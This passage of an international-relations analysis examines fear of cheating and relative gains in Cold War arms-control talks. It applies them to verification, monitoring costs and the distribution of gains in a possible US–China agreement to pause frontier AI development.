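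Studying allies also makes a positive result harder to interpret. The less likely war is between two partners, the more likely a government that resists an unequal deal simply wants more for itself or is protecting a domestic industry. Milner complained that studies of cooperation in this period neglected domestic politics. A European government might keep American firms out of its telephone contracts to protect its own manufacturers, even if the contracts would add nothing to American power. The Tokyo Round codes are good evidence that the division of gains can obstruct agreement between allies, but poor evidence that fear of a stronger partner was the reason.

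### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That June, Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors could enter any country. States that broke the rules would be punished, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

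Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic bombs first, destroy existing ones within three months and work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

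The American demand for inspection and punishment reflected a fear of cheating. If the United States destroyed its bombs and another country secretly built a few, the victim might be unable to retaliate. Such an agreement needs very reliable detection, as the earlier calculations showed. It also needs a response that the violator cannot block, which is why Baruch cared so much about removing the veto.

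The Soviet objection was largely about what would happen if everyone complied. While the authority set up its controls, the United States would keep its bombs, and the Soviet Union would open its mines and laboratories to foreigners and give up its own attempt to build a bomb. Even after the last American bomb was gone, American scientists would still know how to make another and Soviet scientists would not. Perfect inspection would not have removed either disadvantage. The Americans could have closed the knowledge gap by teaching the Soviets what they knew, but that would have made Soviet cheating easier.

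The Soviets also had reason to fear a broken promise, since nobody could force the United States to give up its bombs once it had learned what it wanted about Soviet industry. The United States wanted inspection to come first, which would expose the Soviet Union while the American monopoly continued. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first, which would require the United States to give up its bombs before it could inspect anyone else.

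Stalin may also have preferred a bomb to any agreement that left him without one. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. If he preferred the bomb, neither better inspection nor a fairer timetable would have saved the plan.

### The disarmament talks of 1955

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed reducing armed forces and banning nuclear weapons, and it accepted troop limits that Britain and France had suggested. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, found that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms that month. The talks still failed, and declassified American documents led Evangelista to conclude that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. In game theory terms, the situation was Deadlock rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

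Some of the evidence took decades to emerge. In 1982 American officials refused to declassify much of a June 1955 memorandum by Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson. Evangelista obtained the full text only in 1989.

In 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, privately told Defense Secretary Wilson that it was "most unrealistic" to expect any disarmament agreement with the Soviet Union that did not seriously harm American security (State Department, *Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense*, 1954). Six months later, at a meeting with Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, the Defense Department argued against any disarmament for the foreseeable future (State Department, *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955*).

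Much of the Defense Department's case concerned cheating. Robert Anderson, Wilson's deputy, expected the United States to keep an agreement more faithfully than the Soviet Union would, and saw no benefit in one that the Soviets could evade. Major General Herbert Loper pointed out that nobody could account fully for the nuclear material states had already produced. Even the UN control plan, which grew out of Baruch's, therefore could not guarantee that every bomb was gone. Robert Bowie of the State Department, who was more hopeful about inspection, added that the problem got harder each year as stocks grew.

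Anderson also raised a worry about relative gains. American factories could by then switch quickly to making weapons, and they would lose that ability if the United States disarmed and kept its word. Anderson argued that a totalitarian state could switch back more easily. The Soviet Union could thus improve its relative position while complying fully. This is better evidence for the realist argument than anything in the Tokyo Round, because the danger Anderson described was military.

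A ban could also appeal to a state that expected to gain relative power from it. Dulles recalled that President Eisenhower had been willing to eliminate nuclear weapons without insisting on cuts in conventional forces. With its industry safe from nuclear attack, the United States would be well placed to deter or win a general war.

Dulles doubted that the United States could agree on any plan with a powerful country it did not trust. But he thought it had to keep trying, because the world would see a refusal as a wish to keep its nuclear superiority. Gerard Smith, who later led the American delegation to SALT I, asked whether the group supported an idea in Loper's paper of designing a plan to be as unacceptable as possible to the Soviet Union. Wilson said he would not accept this, and Loper explained that he had not meant the United States to be insincere.

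Fearon interpreted the American position as hard bargaining. In a memorandum of June 1955, Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the greater military potential of the United States gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". He seems to have thought that the United States could bear the cost of an arms race for longer than its rival, and to have been waiting for better terms, which a government in Deadlock would not do.

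Eisenhower also worried about bargaining. His special assistant on disarmament, Harold Stassen, presented a new plan in May 1955. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Eisenhower's warning that if the plan leaked, the Soviets would treat whatever they learned as their minimum and press for concessions that the United States could not make.

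Stassen's plan dropped the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons and focused on giving warning of a surprise attack. Because the United States would keep its large nuclear force during a first phase of perhaps five or ten years, Stassen saw no great danger if the Soviets smuggled a few bombs to China in that time. Undetected cheating was less dangerous under this looser limit than under a complete ban, so the limit needed less verification.

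That July, at a summit in Geneva, Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military sites and let each other photograph them from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told him afterwards that the idea was impractical and mainly propaganda, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The charge had some basis in Dulles's case. Fearon notes that Dulles supported this "Open Skies" proposal because it would divert pressure for arms control while the United States was doing well in the arms race. A government may therefore propose better verification without intending to sign an agreement, even if the proposal is accepted.

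Evangelista and Fearon may each be right about different officials. The Joint Chiefs wrote as if no agreement would be acceptable, while Dulles wrote as if a better one would come later. Evangelista thought the Chiefs could block concessions. Fearon replied that they had no formal veto, though they could testify against a treaty in Congress. On either account, better monitoring alone would probably not have produced a treaty in 1955, because officials not only distrusted Soviet promises but also believed the United States would do better without a deal, at least for the time being.

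### The test ban of 1963

Fear of cheating had a clearer effect on talks on nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing from 1958 to 1961 without a treaty. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a set of case studies from the American research organisation CNA, describes this pause as a partial success that later failed. By July 1963 the two governments had been discussing a ban on all tests for six years.

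The main difficulty was underground tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so American senators insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders, who suspected that inspectors would spy, would allow very few visits. Early in 1963 they offered up to three a year, and the Americans asked for seven.

The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in the summer of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each side could detect the banned tests without entering the other's territory. If one side resumed them, the other would soon know and could do the same before falling far behind, so a violation offered little reward.

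The test ban comes close to a controlled comparison, because the same two governments, in the same summer, accepted the part of a ban that they could check for themselves and rejected the part that they could not. This supports the view that fear of cheating had been the obstacle to the wider ban. A rival explanation is that both militaries wanted to keep developing weapons, which underground tests let them do. Either motive could explain the argument over whether to allow three inspection visits or seven.

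The negotiators of the 1963 text agreed on a limit that was easy to enforce and left out what would have been hard to enforce. A reader who looked only at the text might therefore conclude that enforcement had never been a problem.

### SALT I

Reconnaissance satellites, which came into use in the early 1960s, made it possible to count missile silos from space. The Soviets still refused to admit American inspectors, but they accepted monitoring by "national technical means", the 1972 agreements' term for satellites and similar methods. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Fearon cites, thought that arms control could have made almost no progress if the two countries had not tolerated each other's satellites.

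Even with better monitoring, the United States and the Soviet Union still argued in SALT I, mainly about how many anti-missile systems each side could have and where, which offensive missiles to count, and at what levels to limit them. The two forces were so different that no single number was obviously fair. The agreement on offensive weapons froze the Soviet Union at about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States at 1,054. But it did not limit bombers or the number of warheads per missile, and the United States was ahead in both. Congress approved the agreement but asked the president to seek equal limits in any later treaty.

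Until satellites let each side count the other's missiles, there was little point in arguing about how many each should have.

Relative power was clearly at stake in SALT I, since a large enough lead in missiles might have been dangerous. But it was not a relative-gains problem in Fearon's strict sense, because the negotiators found a division both sides would accept by letting each lead in something. A future treaty on a single technology might offer fewer chances to trade one lead for another.

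Some American officials still objected that the United States could not monitor compliance well enough. Fearon thought that such military objections, in the 1950s and again over SALT I, were often an acceptable cover for disliking the terms. Dulles's warning in January 1955 suggests why this cover was useful. By asking for more inspectors, a government can sound prudent without alarming its allies by admitting that it wants to stay ahead. Opponents of a treaty can also demand verification that they know the other side will reject.

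If an official sincerely objects to an agreement for fear of cheating, the objection should weaken as monitoring improves. An official who responds to each improvement by asking for even stricter monitoring is more likely to be objecting to the terms. The demand for strict monitoring is ambiguous on its own, because a government that really fears a hidden bomb will also make it.

Insincere complaints about monitoring make fear of cheating look more important than it was, while the selection of cases makes it look less important. Historians have to correct for both.

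### Experiments on public opinion

Researchers can describe a policy to thousands of people, change only what the other country gets, and see whether support changes. This lets them separate dislike of a partner's gain from desire for a larger gain of one's own. They can seldom do this with negotiating records, because they cannot rerun a negotiation such as SALT I with a smaller gain for the Soviet Union.

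Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, did this with a nationally representative sample of 2,350 Americans in December 2013. They randomly assigned each person to read about one of three kinds of trade policy, and varied how many jobs each country would gain or lose. Respondents rated their support on a four-point scale and then wrote down what they were thinking. The table shows the share whose comments favoured Americans or favoured the people of the other country.

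| Policy | Respondents | Comments favouring Americans | Comments favouring the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States loses jobs, its partner gains | 780 | 52.8 per cent | 9.8 per cent |
| The United States gains jobs, its partner loses | 776 | 35.2 per cent | 19.2 per cent |
| Both gain jobs | 794 | 23.1 per cent | 22.4 per cent |

People cared a great deal about their own country's gain. Average support for a policy was 69 per cent higher when the United States gained jobs than when it lost them. Only 22 per cent favoured a policy that would cost one American job and create 1,000 abroad.

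The partner's gain made almost no difference to average support. Among people who read that the United States would gain jobs, support averaged 2.78 in one group and 2.74 in the other, depending on whether the partner gained or lost. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). But a minority was more supportive when the partner lost: people who strongly favoured hierarchy between groups, and people who already believed that trade helps one country's workers by hurting another's.

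This is weaker evidence against Grieco than it may seem. In the third policy, both countries gained roughly the same amount, so the United States did not fall behind. A strictly defensive state would be equally happy with the second and third policies. The experiment mainly tests whether people want their country to be ahead, as in Gowa's reading of Waltz. Grieco's formula does predict a difference between the two policies, because it treats a lead as a benefit, but Mutz and Kim did not find that difference on average.

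Yeung and Quek (2022) ran a survey experiment during the trade war between China and the United States and found that, when both sides gained from trade, the relative size of the gains did influence people's opinions. The two studies used different designs, so the trade war may not explain the difference in their results. But that explanation would fit Rousseau's finding in *Motivations for Choice* (2002) that the importance people attach to relative gains depends on their own beliefs, the nature of the opponent and the situation.

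Rousseau also found that people often follow neither school's assumption. Some choose equal shares, and some change their approach with the stakes. *Motivations for Choice* gives the example of people who compare their gains with the other side's but consider only their own position when facing losses. If governments behaved the same way, a single k could not describe them. They might object to a rival getting the larger share of a new benefit but accept it in an agreement that prevented a disaster.

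Governments may not behave like the respondents in the trade experiments, who were thinking about jobs, lost nothing by refusing and had no intelligence agency to tell them what a rival might do with its gains. Defence officials think about weapons and plan for the worst case. Surveys can therefore show that some people dislike a partner's gain in itself, but not that Eisenhower's advisers did, or that Powell was wrong to trace the concern to the threat of force.

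Public opinion matters more directly when a treaty needs approval at home. In the United States, approval takes two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can defeat a treaty that the president and most voters support. A minority that objects to a rival's gains may therefore be enough to block a treaty, especially if its senators can say they are worried about verification.

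## Whether verification can remove the fear of cheating on AI limits

Countries can count each other's missile silos in satellite photographs. A satellite photograph of a data centre, a large building full of computer chips where companies train and run AI models, shows the roof and cooling equipment but not what the chips are computing. Two rivals that agreed to limit AI would therefore need each other's help with verification (gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties are keeping an agreement), and much more of it than the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other under SALT I.

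Verification would have to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, which is the condition the earlier formula for q expresses. It would also have to detect a violation while the victim could still respond, and be safe for the inspected state, since anyone who can find a hidden violation can find other secrets too.

### What inspectors see besides violations

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) found that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why states refuse arms control. A state that wants to prove it is keeping a treaty can let the other side inspect its factories, so this fear alone does not explain why states fail to sign when both would save money by not arming.

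Coe and Vaynman base their answer on a model in which state B can arm in secret and state A tries to watch it. (They show in an online appendix that the results are similar when both can arm.) In each period, B can spend money on a new weapon, with some chance of success. A can respond by arming, imposing sanctions or attacking. All of this uses up resources or does damage, so both could gain from a deal in which B does not arm and A gives it better terms in their other disputes. A may check compliance using only its own satellites and spies, or B may also admit inspectors and hand over information.

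Any deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that A's chance of catching B must be high enough to deter B from cheating. That chance must be higher the faster B could build the weapon and the more the weapon would change the balance of power. Limiting a country with nuclear expertise to a hundred bombs takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden bombs change the balance less when the country already has a hundred. The security requirement is that A must not learn so much of military value from monitoring B that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal.

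Some invented numbers show how the two can conflict. Suppose keeping the deal is worth 10 points to A.

| Access that B allows | Chance that A detects a violation | What A could gain by exploiting what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 per cent | 0 |
| Declared sites, with notice | 40 per cent | 4 |
| Declared sites, without notice | 60 per cent | 8 |
| Any site at any time | 95 per cent | 25 |

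If a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter B, A and B can agree on unannounced visits to declared sites. If the weapon becomes quicker to build, deterring B might require an 80 per cent chance, which only access to any site can provide. But A would then gain 25 by using what it learned from inspections, compared with 10 by keeping its word. B therefore refuses, and the deal fails even if B never meant to cheat.

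In Coe and Vaynman's model, some level of monitoring would always support a deal if it revealed only violations, however tempting it was to cheat. In the repeated game described earlier, a large enough temptation made cheating worthwhile even when detection was certain, because the cheater gained for a full year before the victim reacted. Coe and Vaynman assume much shorter periods. If A sees a violation at once, B gets no more by cheating than it would have got by arming with no deal, and A responds at the same speed as it would have without one.

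That reasoning holds only if A can respond to cheating as well as it could have if it had never signed. A country that has closed its laboratories and moved its researchers to other work is less able to respond than one that kept racing. If a treaty required these steps, A might have good reason to fear cheating even with perfect verification.

### Iraq and earlier arms limits

Coe and Vaynman's most detailed case is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded largely to stop programmes that were no longer running. Both governments would have been better off if Iraq had proved that it had disarmed.

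The United States had reason to demand a lot of proof. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before 1991 and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Inspectors learned about the rest only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 2002, American intelligence agencies saw the lack of direct evidence as what they would expect from a government so good at hiding things.

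The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting his life. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior Americans took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

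Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted the inspections if it could have done so safely, and that this would have prevented the war. This assumes that the United States would have left Saddam in power once it was satisfied about the weapons, though it had been trying to remove him for years. The case is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that a government may refuse inspectors even when it is keeping its promises, so a refusal does not prove guilt.

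The arms conferences between the world wars show that how easily a limit can be verified depends on the kind of weapon. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies and reporters could follow the work. They could not agree on limits for armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to making bombers, so inspectors would have had to enter them to check an air limit. Britain refused such inspections, partly because they would reveal how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, a friendly country that was relying on a British guarantee.

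AI chips, like aircraft factories and unlike battleships, have both civilian and military uses. Companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies can use the same chips, and an inspector can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such visits to its own plants. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, it settled for access to one missile factory. A sensor there could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged the remaining risk acceptable.

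Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure does not show how much of that spending safer inspections would have prevented.

### Khrushchev's cat

When American and British negotiators arrived in Moscow in July 1963 for the talks that produced the partial test ban, Khrushchev told them he would accept no inspections, not even the two or three a year he had offered before. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, assured him that the United States did not intend to use inspections to spy. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev said this reminded him of a cat that promised to eat only mice and leave alone the bacon in the room. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the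 cat, Khrushchev answered that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

There is evidence that Khrushchev meant this, although a leader who simply wanted to go on testing underground could have said the same thing. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on talks the year before quotes the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, who thought Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. According to a secret 1963 paper for the US arms control agency, which Coe and Vaynman cite, the main Soviet concern about inspection was military, because access might reveal targets. The Soviet Union had also accepted inspections under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, where they put none of its military secrets at risk.

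Khrushchev did agree to "black boxes", automatic instruments that would record ground tremors but, unlike inspectors, could not be used to spy on missile bases. Several recent proposals for checking AI limits follow the same principle.

### What an AI limit would have to check

One detailed proposal is Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises its terms. In 2029 the American and Chinese governments promise not to race each other to superintelligence. They halt development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each government declares its computing hardware, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited clusters of chips and must make their research transparent.

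Some of these terms are much easier to check than others. Chips are physical objects, and making the best ones takes a supply chain that runs through several countries. Large data centres need buildings and power that a rival can look for from outside. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubted that spying and hacking could give a state reliable, continuous knowledge of every computation in a rival's data centres, so the state would need the rival's cooperation to get it.

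The report assessed several kinds of agreement, both as things stood in 2025 and after five years of serious work.

| Agreement | Could states verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared AI project | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

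A limit on training large models belongs in the second row. Harack and colleagues reached their hopeful answer even though they deliberately chose difficult assumptions. They supposed that developers could spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve rapidly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. But they expected AI computations to remain largely unverifiable unless governments had the political will to make the effort.

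Research is harder to observe than training. A better algorithm lets a developer build a more capable model with the same chips, and a researcher can memorize the idea and take it elsewhere. Inspectors could interview staff or work alongside them. Harack and colleagues thought such schemes would be relatively quick to set up but too insecure and unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone.

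Controls on chips would still catch part of this research, because testing an idea at scale takes a lot of computation. But as algorithms improve, training a dangerous model takes less computation. A training limit low enough in the first year of a treaty could be too high by the third, and the inspecting state might not know. Exempting the most powerful gaming chips would make the problem worse, because they are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

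### Checking a computation without seeing it

Harack and colleagues propose a way for a state to prove that its computations followed the rules while keeping their contents secret. The state first makes a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that a computer derives from a piece of data. The string does not reveal the data, but if the state produces the data later, anyone can check that it matches the string, so the state cannot substitute more innocent-looking data.

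As a data centre trains or runs a model, its hardware would produce commitments to the code, the model and the other data used. The two rivals would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The inspected state would send its real data there in encrypted form, and the centre's machines would check that it matched the commitments. The machines would then test whether the computation had complied with the treaty, perhaps using tests that the inspecting state kept secret. The inspecting state would receive only the result.

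If this worked perfectly, it would remove Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because A could detect violations without learning anything else. In the table of invented numbers, the chance of detection would rise while A's gain from exploiting what it learned stayed near zero.

Some leading AI chips already have the "confidential computing" features that one version of the design needs. Another version would put new devices in the network equipment to make commitments about all the traffic. The underlying technologies are mature, but Harack and colleagues saw many unanswered questions about the cost, difficulty and time of using them at scale. Devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features on the chips would take years to spread. They would also be hard to trust, because nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished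 leading-edge chip without destroying it.

Both versions still require people to visit the data centre to confirm that it has no hidden chips or unrecorded cables, and then to keep watching for tampering. If the same building also houses military systems, these visits again raise Khrushchev's worry that inspectors would spy. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI hardware away from sensitive sites, which they could do long before any negotiation begins.

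The design also cannot help with an undeclared data centre, because the hardware there sends no commitments to anyone. Finding such a site would depend on satellites, spies and records of chip sales. The neutral data centre would also be an attractive target for both sides' hackers.

These weaknesses matter more when a cheater could win more. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on security policy, says that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability. A race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly on advanced AI may offer no such basis for restraint. If states believe the prize is that large, they will need a higher chance of detecting cheating than they needed for missiles, and flaws that would be acceptable in a missile treaty might prevent an AI treaty.

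### How long there would be to respond

Even a safe and accurate inspection system can detect cheating too late. The economist Gan modelled a pause in AI development by a leading country and a follower six months behind, and asked how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly resumed work while the leader kept to the pause.

At the start of the pause, the follower is 12 months from catching up, twice the original lag, because most of its progress came from picking up the leader's ideas. Suppose it is 60 points behind and gains 10 points a month, 8 from the leader's ideas and 2 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months, but it has less left to copy as the gap closes. When it is 30 points behind, it gains only 6 points a month, 4 of them from the leader's ideas. It therefore takes about 12 months to draw level. In Gan's main example, the leader's ideas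 account for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The main example sets the restart time at zero.

The window shrinks even if both countries comply, because both keep installing chips. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so this doubles research capacity every year. A follower that begins cheating in the second year starts from the same place as one that cheated on the first day, but it moves faster. The time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a violation would be in time if the cheating began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

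How much monitoring would deter the follower? In the letters used earlier, Gan's payoffs are T = 3.2 for cheating successfully, R = 2.5 when both comply, P = 1 when both race, and S = 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. If the leader discovers the violation within the window, it restarts, and the follower gets P. If not, the follower gets T. Compliance is at least as good as this gamble if the chance of discovery within the window is at least

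(T−R)/(T−P) = 0.7/2.2,

or about 32 per cent. This is the earlier condition for a decisive violation, without discounting.

Gan assumes that inspectors' findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). With a 12-month window, a 32 per cent chance requires an m of about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. If the window is half as long, m has to double to keep the same chance.

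Governments will also accept monitoring only if it costs them no more than they gain from cooperating. Each gains R−P, or 1.5, by cooperating instead of racing. Monitoring costs each of them 27m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The table compares the cost of the monitoring needed with the gain from cooperating.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Cost to each country | Is cooperation worth the cost? |
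|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, 18.9 months into Plan A's planned five-year pause. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would do better by racing than by paying for it.

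### What would lengthen or shorten an agreement

Gan recalculated the last date at which cooperation is supportable under other conditions.

| Change to the main example | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
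| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research | Never supportable |

(The figure of 31.8 is where the model stops applying to a 36-month pause. By then the time left is shorter than the follower's catch-up time, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could pass it.)

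Matched safety research makes the pause less dangerous, which raises R from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and each government is willing to spend more on monitoring.

The last row matters most for close rivals. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would allow even these two countries to begin an agreement. Cheaper verification can therefore determine whether near equals reach any agreement, while it is only a convenience when one side is well ahead.

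These calculations show when cheating is not worthwhile, but a government may still feel unsafe at that point. At the minimum level of monitoring, a follower that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The governments in Gan's model accept this risk because they know each other's payoffs and can see that the gamble is not worth taking. A real government might worry that its rival values victory more highly than it admits. Limiting the chance of successful cheating to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require an m of about 0.19, which would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating.

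### What the model assumes

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the timings from judgements in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The dates are therefore not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan also assumes that restraint preserves each side's share of control, that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. The last assumption is doubtful even within the example. If the follower cheated while the leader waited out the full 36 months, the leader would fall behind but still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating would benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead before then.

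The dates depend heavily on assumptions about risk. When Gan used the scenario's own figures, a race starting at the beginning of the pause had an 80 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join that race, so its threat to restart would not be credible, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower from cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. With these figures, cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

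The shrinking window is a more reliable result than any of the dates, because it follows from computing power growing while AI development stands still. One possible remedy is a treaty that limits the number of chips as well as their use, since chips are the easiest thing for inspectors to count. Coe and Vaynman noted that the great powers had a similar option between the world wars. Banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, would have made limits on armies easier to check, if the powers had been willing to bear the economic cost. A cap on chips would also be expensive for civilian users. And it would address only part of the problem, because researchers could keep finding better algorithms, which Gan's model does not treat separately and inspectors would struggle to detect.

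Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the danger of revealing secrets. Coe and Vaynman count that danger but leave out the resources, because they think inspectors' budgets are usually trivial compared with the costs of arming and war. A government would have to consider both. If it minded the risk to its secrets as much as the resources spent, monitoring would in effect cost twice as much, and no agreement could begin in Gan's main example. A privacy-preserving design could remove most of that extra cost if building and guarding the neutral data centre cost less than the secrets were worth.

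## Whether unequal gains would block an AI limit that could be verified

If the neutral data centre works, the United States and China can each see immediately whether the other is keeping an AI limit. Either government might still refuse to sign, because a limit that both keep could help its rival more. The Baruch Plan had this problem, since perfect inspection would not have closed the gap in knowledge between American and Soviet scientists. An AI limit could likewise keep one country behind the other, or deprive the leader of an advantage that was about to grow.

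### Who gains from a limit

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Two similar-sounding limits would affect this lead differently. If each country agreed to stop at its current level, the United States would keep its lead. If each agreed not to build anything more capable than today's best model, the United States would have to stop at once, while China could continue until it caught up.

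A cap on the computing power used to train a model is easier to check than a cap on capability, but its effect on the gap is harder to predict. Finke notes that such a cap would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) add that a country with more chips could use the spare ones to run AI research assistants, which would find better algorithms and so lead to better assistants. An equal cap on training could therefore favour the country with more chips, much as the missile treaty described earlier let B spend its savings on submarines.

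A leader also has to compare the limit with what would happen without it. If AI speeds up AI research, a seven-month lead may become much larger, and a leader that stops gives up that growth even if the gap never narrows. But if spies and imitators would soon have erased the lead, a freeze protects it. Similarly, a follower may dislike being frozen seven months behind but prefer that to falling two years behind.

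### A pause that helps the follower more

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose the future is worth 10 units to the two countries together if they avoid catastrophe, and nothing if they do not. After a race, the leader would have 70 per cent of the value and the follower 30 per cent, but the two would have only a 50 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Under a pause, the split would be 55 to 45, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 90 per cent.

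| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of a race | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected value of a pause | 4.95 | 4.05 |
| Gain from pausing | 1.45 | 2.55 |

The leader and the follower both gain from the pause, but the follower gains 1.1 more. Under Grieco's formula, the pause improves the leader's position by 1.45 − 1.1k, where k measures how much a state minds the other gaining more. The leader therefore refuses if k is above 1.32. If the chance of surviving a race were 60 per cent, the leader would refuse at any k above 0.5.

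| Chance of surviving a race | Value of a race to the leader | The leader refuses the pause if |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.4 | Never |
| 40 per cent | 2.8 | k is above 3.07 |
| 50 per cent | 3.5 | k is above 1.32 |
| 60 per cent | 4.2 | k is above 0.50 |
| 70 per cent | 4.9 | k is above 0.03 |
| 80 per cent | 5.6 | Always |

So the leader's answer depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. At an 80 per cent chance of survival, it refuses the pause even if k is zero, because a race is worth 5.6 to it and the pause only 4.95. Concern for relative gains isn't needed to explain this refusal, since the pause would make the leader worse off in absolute terms.

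Published models use very different figures for this danger. Aarne and Petrie take 10 per cent as a reasonable minimum for the risk of catastrophe in a race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use 15 per cent. Gan uses 75 per cent as the upper end of a range, for development at full speed. With a 15 per cent risk, the leader in the example would reject the 55–45 split whatever its k, but with a 75 per cent risk it would reject the split only if k were above 32. Two officials who care equally about China's position could therefore take opposite sides on a pause because they disagree about the risk.

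Even a strictly defensive leader would have a reason to object to the pause, although it stays ahead in both outcomes. Grieco's defensive states want to prevent others from advancing relative to them, and the pause would let the follower do that.

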